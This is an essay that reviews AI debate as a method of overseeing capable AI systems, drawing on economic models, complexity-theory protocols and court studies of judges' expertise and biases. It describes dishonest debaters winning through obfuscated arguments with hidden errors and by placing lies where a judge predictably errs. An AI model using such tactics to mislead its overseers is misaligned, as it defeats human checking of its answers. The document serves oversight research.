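The bridge records already existed, but litigants often have to pay for their evidence. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a civil case in which each side buys statistical evidence and presents only part of it. The jury starts with a bias and treats the evidence it sees as a random sample, but it still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

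For example, a plaintiff claims that a machine is defective, and £125,000 is at stake. Either side can run tests for £1,000 each, and 80% of tests favour the plaintiff. The jury divides the money in proportion to the number of results it sees in favour of each side. Each side shows the jury only the results that favour it, so a usable result costs the plaintiff £1,250 on average and the defendant £5,000.

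Suppose the jury sees $h$ results favouring the plaintiff and $t$ favouring the defendant. One more favourable result is worth about $125{,}000\,t/(h+t)^2$ to the plaintiff and $125{,}000\,h/(h+t)^2$ to the defendant. Each side keeps buying until this value falls to the cost of getting another favourable result, which happens at $h=16$ and $t=4$. So 80% of the results the jury sees favour the plaintiff, which is the true figure.

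A biased jury might start as if it had already seen three results for the defendant. The defendant then buys one result instead of four, the plaintiff still buys 16, and the jury again arrives at 80%. The correction stops working when the bias is so large that the defendant has no reason to buy anything. If the jury starts as if it had seen 20 results for the defendant, it ends at about 55%.

The jury gets the right figure because the truth makes evidence cheaper for one side. If both sides could forge results at the same price, they would forge equal numbers, and the jury would end at 50% whatever the machine was like. A richer litigant who pays less for each test would also distort the figure. Matching the debaters removes that difference in cost, but it doesn't stop both sides from forging results at the same price.

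In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain why someone might want partisan investigators. A decision maker must choose among two causes and the status quo. Investigators can find hard evidence for a cause, but she cannot observe their effort, so she can reward them only based on her decision. She adopts a cause if she sees evidence for only that cause, and otherwise keeps the status quo.

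Suppose that investigating a cause turns up evidence for it 40% of the time. If a decision maker hires a single investigator and pays him whenever she leaves the status quo, he has a 40% chance of being paid after investigating one cause. Investigating the second raises this only to 48%, because evidence on both sides cancels out. If each cause instead has its own advocate, paid only if that cause wins, investigating raises an advocate's chance of being paid from zero to 24% (0.4 × 0.6, since the opponent must find nothing). The second investigation therefore adds 8 percentage points for the single investigator and 24 for an advocate, so the decision maker can get the same work done for a third of the reward. The single investigator would also gain by concealing the evidence for one cause whenever he found evidence for both.

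The only skill the judge needs in this model is recognising hard evidence. The advantage of using advocates comes from their incentive to look for evidence, so it would remain even if the judge were as clever as they are.

However, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosing a verifiable fact is costly, each advocate may disclose less because others are disclosing, so adding advocates can leave the decision maker worse off. Under some conditions, the opposite happens when the cost falls on concealing or falsifying. A tight word limit in an AI debate acts somewhat like a disclosure cost, because a debater who uses a turn on one fact has to leave out another.

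### Debate as a way of checking long computations

The judges in the economic models understand any fact once they see it. But an AI system's reason for an answer might be a calculation that no person could follow from start to finish. Irving and colleagues modelled this situation with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

They replaced the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. On its own, $H$ can answer the questions in the class called P. If one adviser can hand it a solution to check, it can answer those in NP, which include many puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to mark. With two debaters taking turns, Alice is right if she has an opening statement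 $x_0$ such that for every reply $x_1$ by Bob she has a further statement, and so on, ending with the judge on her side:

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

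One of their examples is counting the primes below $2^{40}$ (about a trillion). Alice states the total and the number in the lower half of the range, which also fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks a half where it is. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 40 splits they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, so the judge only has to do some subtraction and test that one number.

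The theorem assumes a judge who has little time but follows her instructions without error, and it lets the designer choose those instructions to suit the problem. The proof does not cover a judge who is biased or who misreads the question. This is the sort of reason Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. They also note that debate over material the judge cannot see works only if what the debaters reveal is genuine. Debate cannot usefully settle how a coin landed, for example, if nobody shows the judge the coin. The theorem also requires Bob to always know which half of Alice's count is wrong.

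### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a problem that arises because real debaters have limited computing power. They had been testing debate with people as judges and debaters, partly on physics questions, and had written new rules to stop each dishonest tactic they met. For example, to stop an AI debater from changing what an ambiguous statement meant, the rules let its opponent question a copy of it saved earlier in the debate, which didn't know what had been said since. But they found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments known to contain an error that neither debater can locate.

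Their simplest illustration uses factoring, and it can be turned into an argument with a thousand steps. Take a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. 999 of these statements are true, and the honest debater knows that one is false but doesn't know which.

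Even if the judge could check any single range perfectly, one random check would have only a 0.1% chance of exposing the error, and 100 checks would have a 10% chance. Repeatedly halving the list, as in the prime-counting debate, doesn't help either, because the honest debater has to guess about ten times in a row which half contains the error. All of those guesses will be right in about one in a thousand debates.

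The judge could refuse to accept any long argument that she cannot check in full, but this would also punish honest debaters. An honest debater might give a correct argument of 1,000 steps, while the opponent insists that it contains a mistake he can't locate. In both this debate and the factoring one, the judge sees a complicated argument in which almost any step she checks is sound, and two debaters who disagree about how likely a hidden error is. Barnes and Christiano accept that the factoring case is unusually easy to tell apart, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little, but they could not find a similar sign in their physics debates.

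They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough that random checking would find a flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws together would make it fail. They also think experts are often justified in being 90% sure of an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could verify at every step. If so, the problem would affect a large share of the questions a capable system could answer correctly.

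### Two repairs

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which both the judge and the honest debater need only limited computing power. One debater writes out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. If there were 1,000 steps, an honest opponent would find any error by checking each in turn, and the person would check only the step in dispute.

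The method works only if the AI debater can write out its argument in a form a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument may be far too long for the system to produce, even when the system's own calculation was short. To defend a large change to a program, for example, the debater would have to document why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

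*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to following a short path through a long argument, but changes the opponent's task. As in the protocol Buhl and colleagues have in mind, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability of each. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate then moves to that subclaim, which Alice breaks down further. She gains if Bob's next estimates, or a human judgement in the last round, differ from his earlier probability in the direction she predicted. Bob can report that he is unsure where the error is instead of having to find it.

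In the factoring example, Bob is certain that the list of 1,000 ranges contains an error. When Alice splits it in half, he gives each half a 50% chance of being correct. She picks one and splits it again, and he gives each quarter a 75% chance. By the tenth split, he is about 99.9% sure of the single statement that remains. If a person then checks that statement and finds it true, Bob was off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so Alice earns almost nothing for her obfuscation.

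Alice also needs a stable argument to win when she is right, meaning that small doubts about its parts cannot add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Formally, a breakdown into subclaims is $\rho$-stable if an error probability of at most $\epsilon$ in each subclaim changes the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. The claim that most studies favour the drug has $\rho = 4$, so a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about the claim. For a chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold, $\rho$ is 1,000, so a 0.1% doubt about each step can add up to a 100% doubt about the conclusion.

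An honest prover whose only argument is a long, fragile chain of reasoning will therefore tend to lose, as a dishonest one would, because the protocol cannot distinguish between them. This is better than rewarding obfuscation, but the honest arguments that troubled Barnes and Christiano still go unrewarded. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, which are often fragile in this way, and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

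To win with a true claim, the prover must also know the answers to all her subclaims. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. The number of debates needed before training receives a useful signal grows as $\rho^d$ over $d$ rounds, so a chain split in half ten times would need about a thousand. The proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists. It constructs him using the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find him some other way. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

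### How many judgements a debate needs

A developer also has to pay for the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work as the number of bits the judge has to read. In the paper's basic method, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. The judge reads where Bob is pointing, then looks up the result of that step and the two values it was calculated from.

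For a computation of $s$ steps, this takes at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, which is 13 for 1,024 steps and 23 for about a million. More generally, they prove that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only logarithmically with the input's length. When the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge cannot manage with far fewer bits, even if she chooses at random which ones to read.

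They estimate that the judge needs around 20 queries for an input of a million bits. It is safer to treat this as a minimum, since by their formula a computation of a trillion steps on the same input could need 43, which is still very few. The judge uses most of the queried bits only to find where to look, so a person in her place would make one small judgement about one step.

As in the 2018 theorem, the debaters have unlimited computing power. If Bob cannot find the faulty step, it doesn't help that the judge has to read very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not settle whether the judge can still read so little when the debaters have limited power, or how the amount changes when the judge has to consult human values instead of checking a piece of logic.

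### What a more skilful judge adds

The judge's one small judgement still has to be right, and most of the computer-science models assume it is. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns a yes or no to any question, and looks for protocols that consult it as rarely as possible. Prover-estimator debate also uses an oracle. These models define correctness by the oracle's answers, so a person's mistake would count as correct and no debater could expose it.

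A judge's mistakes do more harm when the debaters can predict them. Suppose Alice can place a lie at any one of 1,000 steps, Bob always finds it, and the judge would wrongly accept the lie at 5% of the steps. If Alice can't tell which steps these are, she gets away with lying 5% of the time. If she can, she puts the lie at one of those 50 steps and wins every time. Even if training reduced the judge's errors to 1% of the steps, Alice could choose one of the remaining ten and still win every time.

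In theoretical work cited by Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) found that a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce this risk. In the example, the developer could draw each judge at random from a large pool of people who err at different steps. Alice's success rate would then fall back to around 5%, far lower than against one excellent judge whose ten weak points she knows.

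Some kinds of skill make no difference in these models. When both sides disclose verifiable bridge records, the sceptical judge and the naive judge both reach 94%. Being a better reader can even lead the advocates to offer less information. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) models a decision maker for whom processing information takes effort. When it takes little effort, the two advocates never both offer full information. Above a certain level of effort they can, and the range of prior beliefs for which they can widens as the effort increases. But she doesn't use everything they offer, so this isn't a reason to choose inattentive judges.

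Other skills make one of the models' conditions less necessary. Scepticism can replace a missing opponent when the facts are verifiable. Subject knowledge lets a judge check larger claims directly, which shortens the argument a debater has to write out. In the factoring dispute, a mathematician could accept the primality test as sound, while a layperson would need to see it proved. The mathematician would also know that failing to find a factor is weak evidence that none exists. If this is the main way skill helps, the ability threshold Irving and Askell conjectured would depend on which claims a judge can check, and the same person could be above it in one subject and below it in another.

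## Court records on judges' training and experience

If subject knowledge lets a judge check larger claims, trial judges who have studied a subject or decided many cases in it should make fewer mistakes there. Researchers have looked for this effect in two technical areas of US law, antitrust and patents. They had no list of correct answers, so they counted how often parties appealed and how often higher courts reversed the decisions.

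### A short course in economics

Antitrust law forbids companies from restraining competition, for example by fixing prices, and lets the government block mergers that would substantially lessen competition. Whether a merger would do that is mostly an economic question, and the two sides usually hire economists who disagree.

*Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (Baye and Wright, 2011) covers 714 antitrust decisions published between 1996 and 2006. Federal trial judges wrote 641 of them, and administrative law judges at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator, wrote the other 73. The paper classifies a decision as complex if it contains at least one of 14 terms, such as "econometrics", "regression", "game theory" or "expert report". By this measure, 222 decisions were complex and 492 were simple.

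They also found out which judges had attended a course in basic economics at George Mason University. The course lasted two and a half weeks and covered topics such as competitive markets and the present value of future income. Its teachers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. Judges who had already taken the course wrote 97 of the decisions.

At least one party appealed 50.5% of the complex decisions and 26.2% of the simple ones. Trained judges had 22.7% of their decisions appealed, and other judges had 35.5%. But these raw figures mix different kinds of court. Parties appealed 92% of the decisions made inside the FTC, where most cases were complex and no judge had taken the course. Baye and Wright used a statistical model to adjust for the year, the type of case, the type of plaintiff and the region. They also ran the model without the FTC's own judges. The table gives the change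 in the probability of an appeal, in percentage points.

| | All 714 decisions | Federal trial judges only |
|---|---|---|
| Complex case instead of simple, untrained judge | +10.7 | +9.6 |
| Trained judge instead of untrained, simple case | −10.8 | −9.5 |
| Trained judge instead of untrained, complex case | +8.8 | +8.0 |

The effect of complexity is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The effect of training is significant only at the looser 10% level in simple cases, and at neither level in complex ones. Baye and Wright conclude that a basic course helps judges get the economics right in simple cases but doesn't prepare them for a contest between experts.

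This is plausible, since a judge can learn in two weeks why a cartel raises prices but probably not how to find the flaw in a regression. But the figures are weak evidence for it. A 95% range for the effect of training in complex cases, calculated from the published statistics, runs from an appeal rate about 15 points lower to one about 32 points higher. Training could therefore have helped as much in complex cases as in simple ones without the study detecting it.

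Like the appeal rate, the reversal rate was lower for the trained judges, but it is based on even fewer cases. Higher courts reversed 13.6% of the trained judges' appealed decisions and 23.7% of the untrained judges'. The trained judges had three reversals out of 22, so two more would almost have closed the gap.

Judges chose whether to take the course, so those who took it may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Baye and Wright's estimates hardly changed when they controlled for the appointing president's party, advanced degrees and the number of antitrust opinions the judge had already written, but they accept that they cannot rule out such differences. Having written earlier antitrust opinions made no detectable difference to appeals, though many judges had written few or none.

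They also note that parties with more money at stake are more likely both to hire experts and to appeal, so the stakes may explain some of the apparent effect of complexity, and that the 14 terms are a rough guide to how hard the economics was. The terms also come from the judge's own written opinion. A trained judge might discuss econometrics that an untrained colleague would leave out, so the same dispute could count as complex for one judge and simple for the other.

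### Practice in patent cases

A patent's claims are sentences that define what the inventor can stop others from making. Before deciding whether a rival has infringed, a court must decide what the words in the claims would mean to a person of ordinary skill in the field. This step is called claim construction, and in 1996 the Supreme Court gave it to judges instead of juries. All patent appeals from the trial courts go to the Federal Circuit, which in the following years decided the meaning without deferring to the trial judge. Patent cases are therefore better than most for looking for differences between trial judges.

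Moore (2001), in *Are District Court Judges Equipped to Resolve Patent Cases?*, studied 323 of these appeals and found that the Federal Circuit thought trial judges had misread claim terms in 33% of the cases. According to Baye and Wright, she also found no difference in reversal rates between Federal Circuit judges with technical backgrounds and those without. Because that comparison covers only the reviewing judges, it doesn't tell us whether a science degree helps a trial judge read a patent correctly.

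Schwartz (2008), in *Practice Makes Perfect?*, expected trial judges to get better at claim construction as the Federal Circuit corrected them, but found no sign of improvement in 952 appeals decided between 1996 and 2007. The Federal Circuit overturned or sent back about 30% of decisions in a judge's first appeal and about 28% after five or more earlier appeals. The rate was 26% for judges who had handled up to ten patent suits and 27% for those who had handled more than 150. The differences between all the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Schwartz suggested that claim construction might have no determinate answer, that trial judges might be unable or unwilling to learn it, or that the Federal Circuit might teach it badly.

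Kesan and Ball (2011), in *Judicial Experience and the Efficiency and Accuracy of Patent Adjudication*, did find that trial judges with more patent experience were less likely to be reversed at least in part. They examined 809 appealed rulings on all kinds of patent issue, and adjusted for the court district, the technology, the legal issue and whether an appeal judge had dissented. For a typical ruling on infringement, their model gives a 26% chance of at least partial reversal if the trial judge has handled 11 patent cases, and 19% if the judge has handled 60. Recent practice mattered more, with the chance falling from 26% for a judge with three patent cases in the past three years to 16% for one with 28. Years on the bench made no difference, and patent experience had no clear overall effect on the chance that the Federal Circuit would reject a ruling completely.

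Kesan and Ball's raw counts are similar to Schwartz's. The Federal Circuit fully upheld 61% of rulings by the five judges with the most patent experience and 62% of rulings by the top hundred. The benefit of experience appeared only after the adjustments, which Schwartz did not make. Kesan and Ball argue that the adjustments are needed because experienced judges work in the busiest patent districts, where the cases may be harder.

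On claim construction alone, Kesan and Ball agree with Schwartz that a judge's total number of patent cases made no difference, but they find that recent cases lowered the chance of partial reversal from 48% to 33%. Their adjustments are an advantage over Schwartz's simple comparisons. However, they tried several measures of experience and two of reversal, which makes a chance result more likely, and they warn that their model explains little of the variation in reversals.

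If Kesan and Ball are right, recent practice in the subject is what helps, and long service as a judge does not replace it. This is mildly discouraging for Irving and Askell's hope that the ability to judge arguments carries across subjects. Schwartz's result is a weak reason to doubt that debate judges could learn from practice, because his judges averaged only 2.3 claim-construction appeals each in eleven years, and a decision on appeal can arrive long after the judge has moved on to other cases. A debate judge practising on questions with known answers could find out within minutes whether each judgment was right.

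Most studies of specialist judges, who should show the effect of practice most clearly, have found no benefit. Schwartz's *Courting specialization* compared ordinary trial judges with the patent-experienced judges of the US International Trade Commission and found no evidence that the Commission's judges interpreted patent claims more accurately. In 2011, Congress set up a ten-year trial of specialisation, the Patent Pilot Program, in which judges in 14 districts could volunteer to take more of the patent cases filed there. *Specialized Trial Courts in Patent Litigation* (Semet, 2019) examined cases filed in the program's first five years and found that the Federal Circuit reversed these volunteers as often as other judges, even after adjusting for the legal issues and the judges' experience.

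Semet found that trial judges who had sat temporarily on the Federal Circuit had fewer reversals in some kinds of case. This may be because they were better judges or because they had learned what the reviewing judges wanted.

Kim's *The Innovation Consequences of Judicial Efficiency* measures a different outcome of the pilot, patent-based innovation. Such innovation rose by 6.1% to 6.9% among firms based in the counties the pilot covered, relative to firms elsewhere. Some of the rise came from firms patenting what they had previously kept as trade secrets. Firms might respond this way to quicker rulings even if the rulings were no more accurate, so the result doesn't contradict Semet's.

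### What appeals and reversals measure

Baye and Wright defend appeals as a measure of error by arguing that the parties have their own economists and must pay to appeal, so an appeal suggests that someone well informed thinks the judge was wrong. But a party with a small chance of success will still appeal if enough money is at stake. Kesan and Ball cite figures showing that parties appeal about half of patent judgments and about a tenth of judgments in other areas, which does not show that patent judges make five times as many mistakes.

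A reversal shows that a higher court disagreed, and the higher court may be wrong. Schwartz describes a dispute over a decking patent in which the trial judge read "board" to mean one made of wood cut from a log. The Federal Circuit reversed him in 2004, holding that a board could be made of other rigid materials. In 2005, after the full court had issued new guidance on reading claims, the same three appeal judges withdrew their opinion and all agreed that a board had to be wooden. A researcher would have scored the same ruling as wrong in 2004 and right in 2005. Moore acknowledges in a footnote that her data really test whether trial judges construe claims the way the Federal Circuit wants.

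Reversals are an even weaker measure of accuracy when the higher court defers to the original fact-finder. *Experts, Generalists, Laypeople -- and the Federal Circuit* (Sipe, 2018) found that the Federal Circuit upholds juries' findings more often than those of any other fact-finder. This is more likely because appeal courts defer to juries, which give no reasons that a court could criticize, than because laypeople are the best fact-finders in patent law.

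Deference also makes it hard to compare reversal rates across periods. In 2015 the Supreme Court told the Federal Circuit to accept a trial judge's findings on the facts behind a claim construction unless those findings were clearly wrong. A fall in reversals after 2015 could come from the new rule, even if trial judges were making as many mistakes as before.

### How settlement can hide a better judge

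Most disputes never produce a decision that a higher court could review. Schwartz cites an estimate that about two thirds of patent suits settle. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the remaining disputes are not a random sample. When both sides can see who would win, they save money by settling, so the cases that reach a court tend to be the close ones.

The same reasoning applies after a ruling, when the parties decide whether to appeal. Suppose Judge Able and Judge Baker each decide 100 disputes. When a ruling is clearly right, the loser gives up. When it is clearly wrong, the winner expects to lose on appeal and settles on the other side's terms. So the parties appeal only the doubtful rulings, and an appeal court that never makes mistakes reverses 30% of them.

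| | Judge Able | Judge Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly right, loser gives up | 76 | 56 |
| Clearly wrong, winner settles | 4 | 24 |
| Doubtful, loser appeals | 20 | 20 |
| Reversals | 6 | 6 |
| All mistakes, including those settled | 10 | 30 |

Baker makes three times as many mistakes as Able, yet both have an appeal rate of 20% and a reversal rate of 30%. Able could even look worse than Baker if lawyers respected her so much that they dropped the weakest half of the 20 appeals against her rulings, ten appeals that would have failed anyway. The appeal court would then reverse six of the remaining ten rulings, doubling her reversal rate to 60% although her rulings hadn't changed.

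Real disputes don't sort themselves into settlements and trials as neatly as Priest and Klein's theory implies. The theory predicts that plaintiffs should win about half of the cases that go to trial, but Schwartz notes that patent holders win almost 70% of their jury trials. He also argues that an appeal costs so little compared with the sums in dispute that the losing side in a patent case will often appeal whoever the judge was. His own check of the data suggested that selection caused a slight bias.

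Even a slight bias matters when a researcher is looking for a difference as small as 26% against 19%, and the direction of the bias is unclear. Semet found that the pilot judges were somewhat better than other judges at getting the parties to settle, which would change the mix of cases that reached the Federal Circuit. Kesan and Ball found no sign that patent experience led judges to push for settlement, but they found weak evidence that it made a ruling more likely.

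For these reasons, the court records do not show that training or experience fails to help. A very large benefit, such as a halving of all reversals, would probably be visible in the records, but a modest one could easily go undetected. Developers choosing debate judges should give these null results little weight.

### Evidence that existed before the dispute

Trial judges also work with different evidence than a debate judge may face. In a patent case, Moore explains, the judge must consider the claims, the inventor's description of the invention and the correspondence with the patent office. The inventor and the office wrote all of this before the lawsuit. Dictionaries and expert witnesses can help the judge understand the technology, but cannot change the plain meaning of a term. In the decking case, the patent described boards cut from logs, and neither side's lawyers could alter that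 description once they saw that it mattered.

An appeal court is confined to the closed record, so it may read the sentence about logs differently, but it won't commission a survey of what carpenters mean by "board".

There may be no such record for a question put to AI debaters. Michael and colleagues gave their debaters a story to quote from, but if a developer asks whether a new training method will make a system more likely to deceive its users, no existing document contains the answer. The debaters may be the only source for most of the relevant facts, and they produce their explanations for the debate, after being assigned a side to support.

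Antitrust cases partly resemble AI debates because the parties create some of the evidence. Economists write expert reports for the lawsuit, and "expert report" is one of the terms Baye and Wright used to classify cases as complex. A basic economics course may not be enough for judges in such cases, because they also have to understand how someone could have slanted the evidence. The study cannot show whether a basic course falls short for this reason or because the economics is difficult.

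Skill at reading documents helps a judge much less when there is no record, because the judge has little to compare the debaters' statements with. Subject knowledge helps more, since it is the judge's only source of information that neither debater supplied. A chemist will notice a false boiling point for a common solvent, while a layperson has to hope that the other debater objects. This advantage shrinks as the debaters' knowledge outgrows the judge's, because a debater that knows what chemists know can make false statements on points where a chemist wouldn't notice them.

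The debate judge may also be able to order new tests, which a trial judge mostly can't do. Skill at weighing testimony is less important when a test can replace it. If two debaters disagree about whether a program crashes on a certain input, a person with no training can run it and see. Knowing which test to order becomes more important.

For example, suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that a program is sound or faulty. One test passes 90% of sound programs and 10% of faulty ones. Another passes 90% of both. If the program passes the first test, the judge should be 90% sure that it is sound. A pass on the second test should leave her at 50%, but a less careful judge might see "passed" and believe the debater who proposed the test. The other debater has a strong incentive to point out that the second test can't distinguish sound programs from faulty ones and to ask for the first test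 instead. The judge therefore doesn't have to think of the right test herself, but she must be able to understand why it is better when a debater explains it.

When a reviewing court can consider only the trial record, evidence that nobody produced at trial is usually lost for good, so much depends on the first judge and the lawyers. An AI developer can reopen a question, so any one judge's skill matters less. Reopening helps less in training, because the model may already have learned from the judge's mistake.

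New tests would also let a developer run the comparison that the court studies could not. The developer could train a randomly chosen half of a group of judges, then give the whole group the same debates on questions that an experiment will later answer. Each verdict could be checked against the experiment's result instead of a higher court's decision, and no disputes would be missing because the parties had settled. The comparison would leave open Irving and Askell's question of whether people who judge such questions well also judge well when nobody can check the answer.

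## Experiments on trial judges, and the rules that exclude evidence

An experimenter can give many judges the same case, so the results don't depend on which disputes settle. Two law professors, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski, and a federal magistrate judge, Andrew Wistrich, have done much of this work with sitting American judges. At training conferences, they handed out short hypothetical cases, or vignettes, and asked each judge to decide them alone and anonymously. Different groups of judges received versions that differed in one detail. If the groups' decisions differed by more than chance would explain, that detail was the cause.

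*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) describes one hypothetical case in which judges set pain-and-suffering damages for a 31-year-old teacher who lost his right arm when a delivery truck hit him. The company admitted fault. Some judges read that the teacher's lawyer had demanded $10 million in failed settlement talks, and were reminded that the law forbade them to consider anything said in those talks. These 38 judges awarded an average of $2.21 million, compared with $808,000 for the 37 judges who saw no figure. In another version, a demand of $175,000 lowered the average from about $1.4 million to $612,000.

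The method can reveal errors without ground truth. Nobody knows the correct award for a lost arm, but a demand that the judges had to ignore should not change it, so at least one group's awards were wrong. The experiment doesn't show which group came closer to the right figure, or how often judges make such mistakes in court, where they hear far more about a case and have more at stake. The averages overstate the change for a typical judge. The $10 million demand raised the median award from $700,000 to $1 million, and the $175,000 demand lowered it from $600,000 to $500,000.

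### Errors that judges share with other people

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common errors of reasoning and found all five, including anchoring. In the anchoring experiment (recounted in Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007, *Blinking on the Bench*), some judges first ruled on a meritless motion to dismiss a serious injury claim. The motion argued that the claim was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that kind of case in federal court. All but two judges rejected it, but the judges who ruled on the motion awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among those who never saw the figure.

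Even an implausible anchor can influence an estimate. In later work on judges and numbers, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie ask whether the average law review article has more or fewer than 11,432,839 words. They expect this ridiculous figure to affect a reader's estimate of the length.

The judges also showed hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. They read about a prisoner who appealed against a penalty for filing a baseless claim. One group was told that the appeal court had upheld the penalty, another that it had cancelled it, and a third that it had ordered a milder one. Each judge then said which result had been most likely. The shares of the three groups choosing the result they had been told added up to 172%, when they would have added up to 100% if being told the result had no influence.

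The judges did better than some other professionals on a question about probability. In the question, a barrel falls from a warehouse and injures a passer-by. Workers there secure one barrel in 1,000 carelessly. A carelessly secured barrel has a 90% chance of falling, and a properly secured one has a 1% chance. Out of 100,000 barrels, about 90 would fall because of carelessness and 999 despite proper care, so the chance that carelessness caused the accident is 90/1,089, or 8.3%. Many people give an answer close to 90% because they confuse the chance of a fall given carelessness with the chance of carelessness given a fall, an error called the inverse fallacy.

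About 40% of the judges chose the correct range from four options, and about 40% chose the highest. Fewer than 20% of doctors had answered a nearly identical medical question correctly. But the doctors had to supply a figure themselves, whereas a judge who guessed had a one-in-four chance of being right, so the judges' advantage may be smaller than it appears.

The 2001 study found the judges somewhat less prone than lay people to the inverse fallacy and to framing effects. Framing effects occur when describing the same options as losses instead of gains changes what people choose. For example, most people prefer a certain gain of $100 to a 50% chance of gaining $200, but prefer a 50% chance of losing $200 to a certain loss of $100. The judges' advantage on framing was at best partial. *Gains, Losses, and Judges* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2018) reported eight studies with more than 1,000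 judges and found that framing influenced how they evaluated legal cases. The 2001 study reported no advantage for anchoring, hindsight bias or egocentric bias, which here meant judges' self-serving estimates of how likely a higher court was to overturn their rulings.

*Blinking on the Bench* adds a test of general reasoning. In one of its three questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the judge must work out the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but most people think of 10 cents. The 252 Florida trial judges who completed the test averaged 1.23 correct answers, between the averages for students at Michigan (1.18) and Harvard (1.43). About 31% got no questions right and 15% got all three right. Years on the bench made no detectable difference. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2009) found a similar reliance on intuition among administrative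 law judges, who decide cases inside government agencies.

Only 28% of the Florida judges solved the bat-and-ball question, and those who gave the wrong answer of 10 cents seemed to find it easier than those who solved it. On average, they thought 91% of their colleagues would get it right, while the judges who solved it estimated 65%. A developer should therefore be wary of trusting a verdict more because the debate judge found the question easy.

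In a debate, if one debater made this mistake and claimed that the ball cost 10 cents, the other could point out that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, which any judge can check. The judges in these experiments had nobody to correct their arithmetic, so the results probably overstate how often judges would make such errors after a debate. Anchoring is more worrying, because the judges in the case of the lost arm read that they had to ignore the settlement demand, and it still affected their awards. A debater who points out that a number is irrelevant might not stop it from influencing the judge.

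### Professional judgement inside and outside its field

Judges who work with the same kind of figure every day might be harder to anchor. Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich tested this with 113 bankruptcy judges, and reported the experiment in *Inside the Bankruptcy Judge's Mind* (2006) and more briefly in *Heuristics and Biases in Bankruptcy Judges* (2007). The judges had to set a new interest rate on a bankrupt debtor's loan. The Supreme Court had recently told them to start from the prime rate, which banks charge their safest customers, and add something for risk. All the judges read that both sides agreed the loan's original rate was irrelevant, and half also read that this rate was 21%.

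Judges who saw the 21% set an average rate of 7.13%, compared with 6.33% for the others. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. The effect was much smaller than in the case of the lost arm, perhaps because the judges had a formula for interest rates and none for pain. The specialists were also susceptible to framing, but they seemed to resist some emotional influences and omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than harm from doing nothing.

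Rachlinski and colleagues conclude that specialisation does not produce better judgement. Their experiment does not establish this, because it included no generalist judges for comparison. It does show that specialists can still make errors of judgement.

Generalist judges showed no clear hindsight bias in one familiar legal task. In the experiment, a police officer beside a parked car smells what he believes is burnt methamphetamine. Some judges decided whether to grant him a search warrant. Others read that he had searched the car without one and found ten pounds of the drug and a murder weapon, and decided whether a court could admit the evidence. Both decisions depend on whether he had probable cause, or good enough grounds, before the search. About 24% of the first group thought he did, compared with 28% of the second. Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the detailed rules on searches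 led judges to work through the law instead of following their intuition. But the experiment had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of ten percentage points, so it could have missed a modest bias.

Dan Kahan and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, tested more directly how far professional judgement extends. They asked 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to interpret statutes in problems that each contained a politically charged but legally irrelevant detail. In one problem, participants had to decide whether leaving water containers in a desert counted as littering. The water was for people crossing the border illegally in one version and for workers building a border fence in the other.

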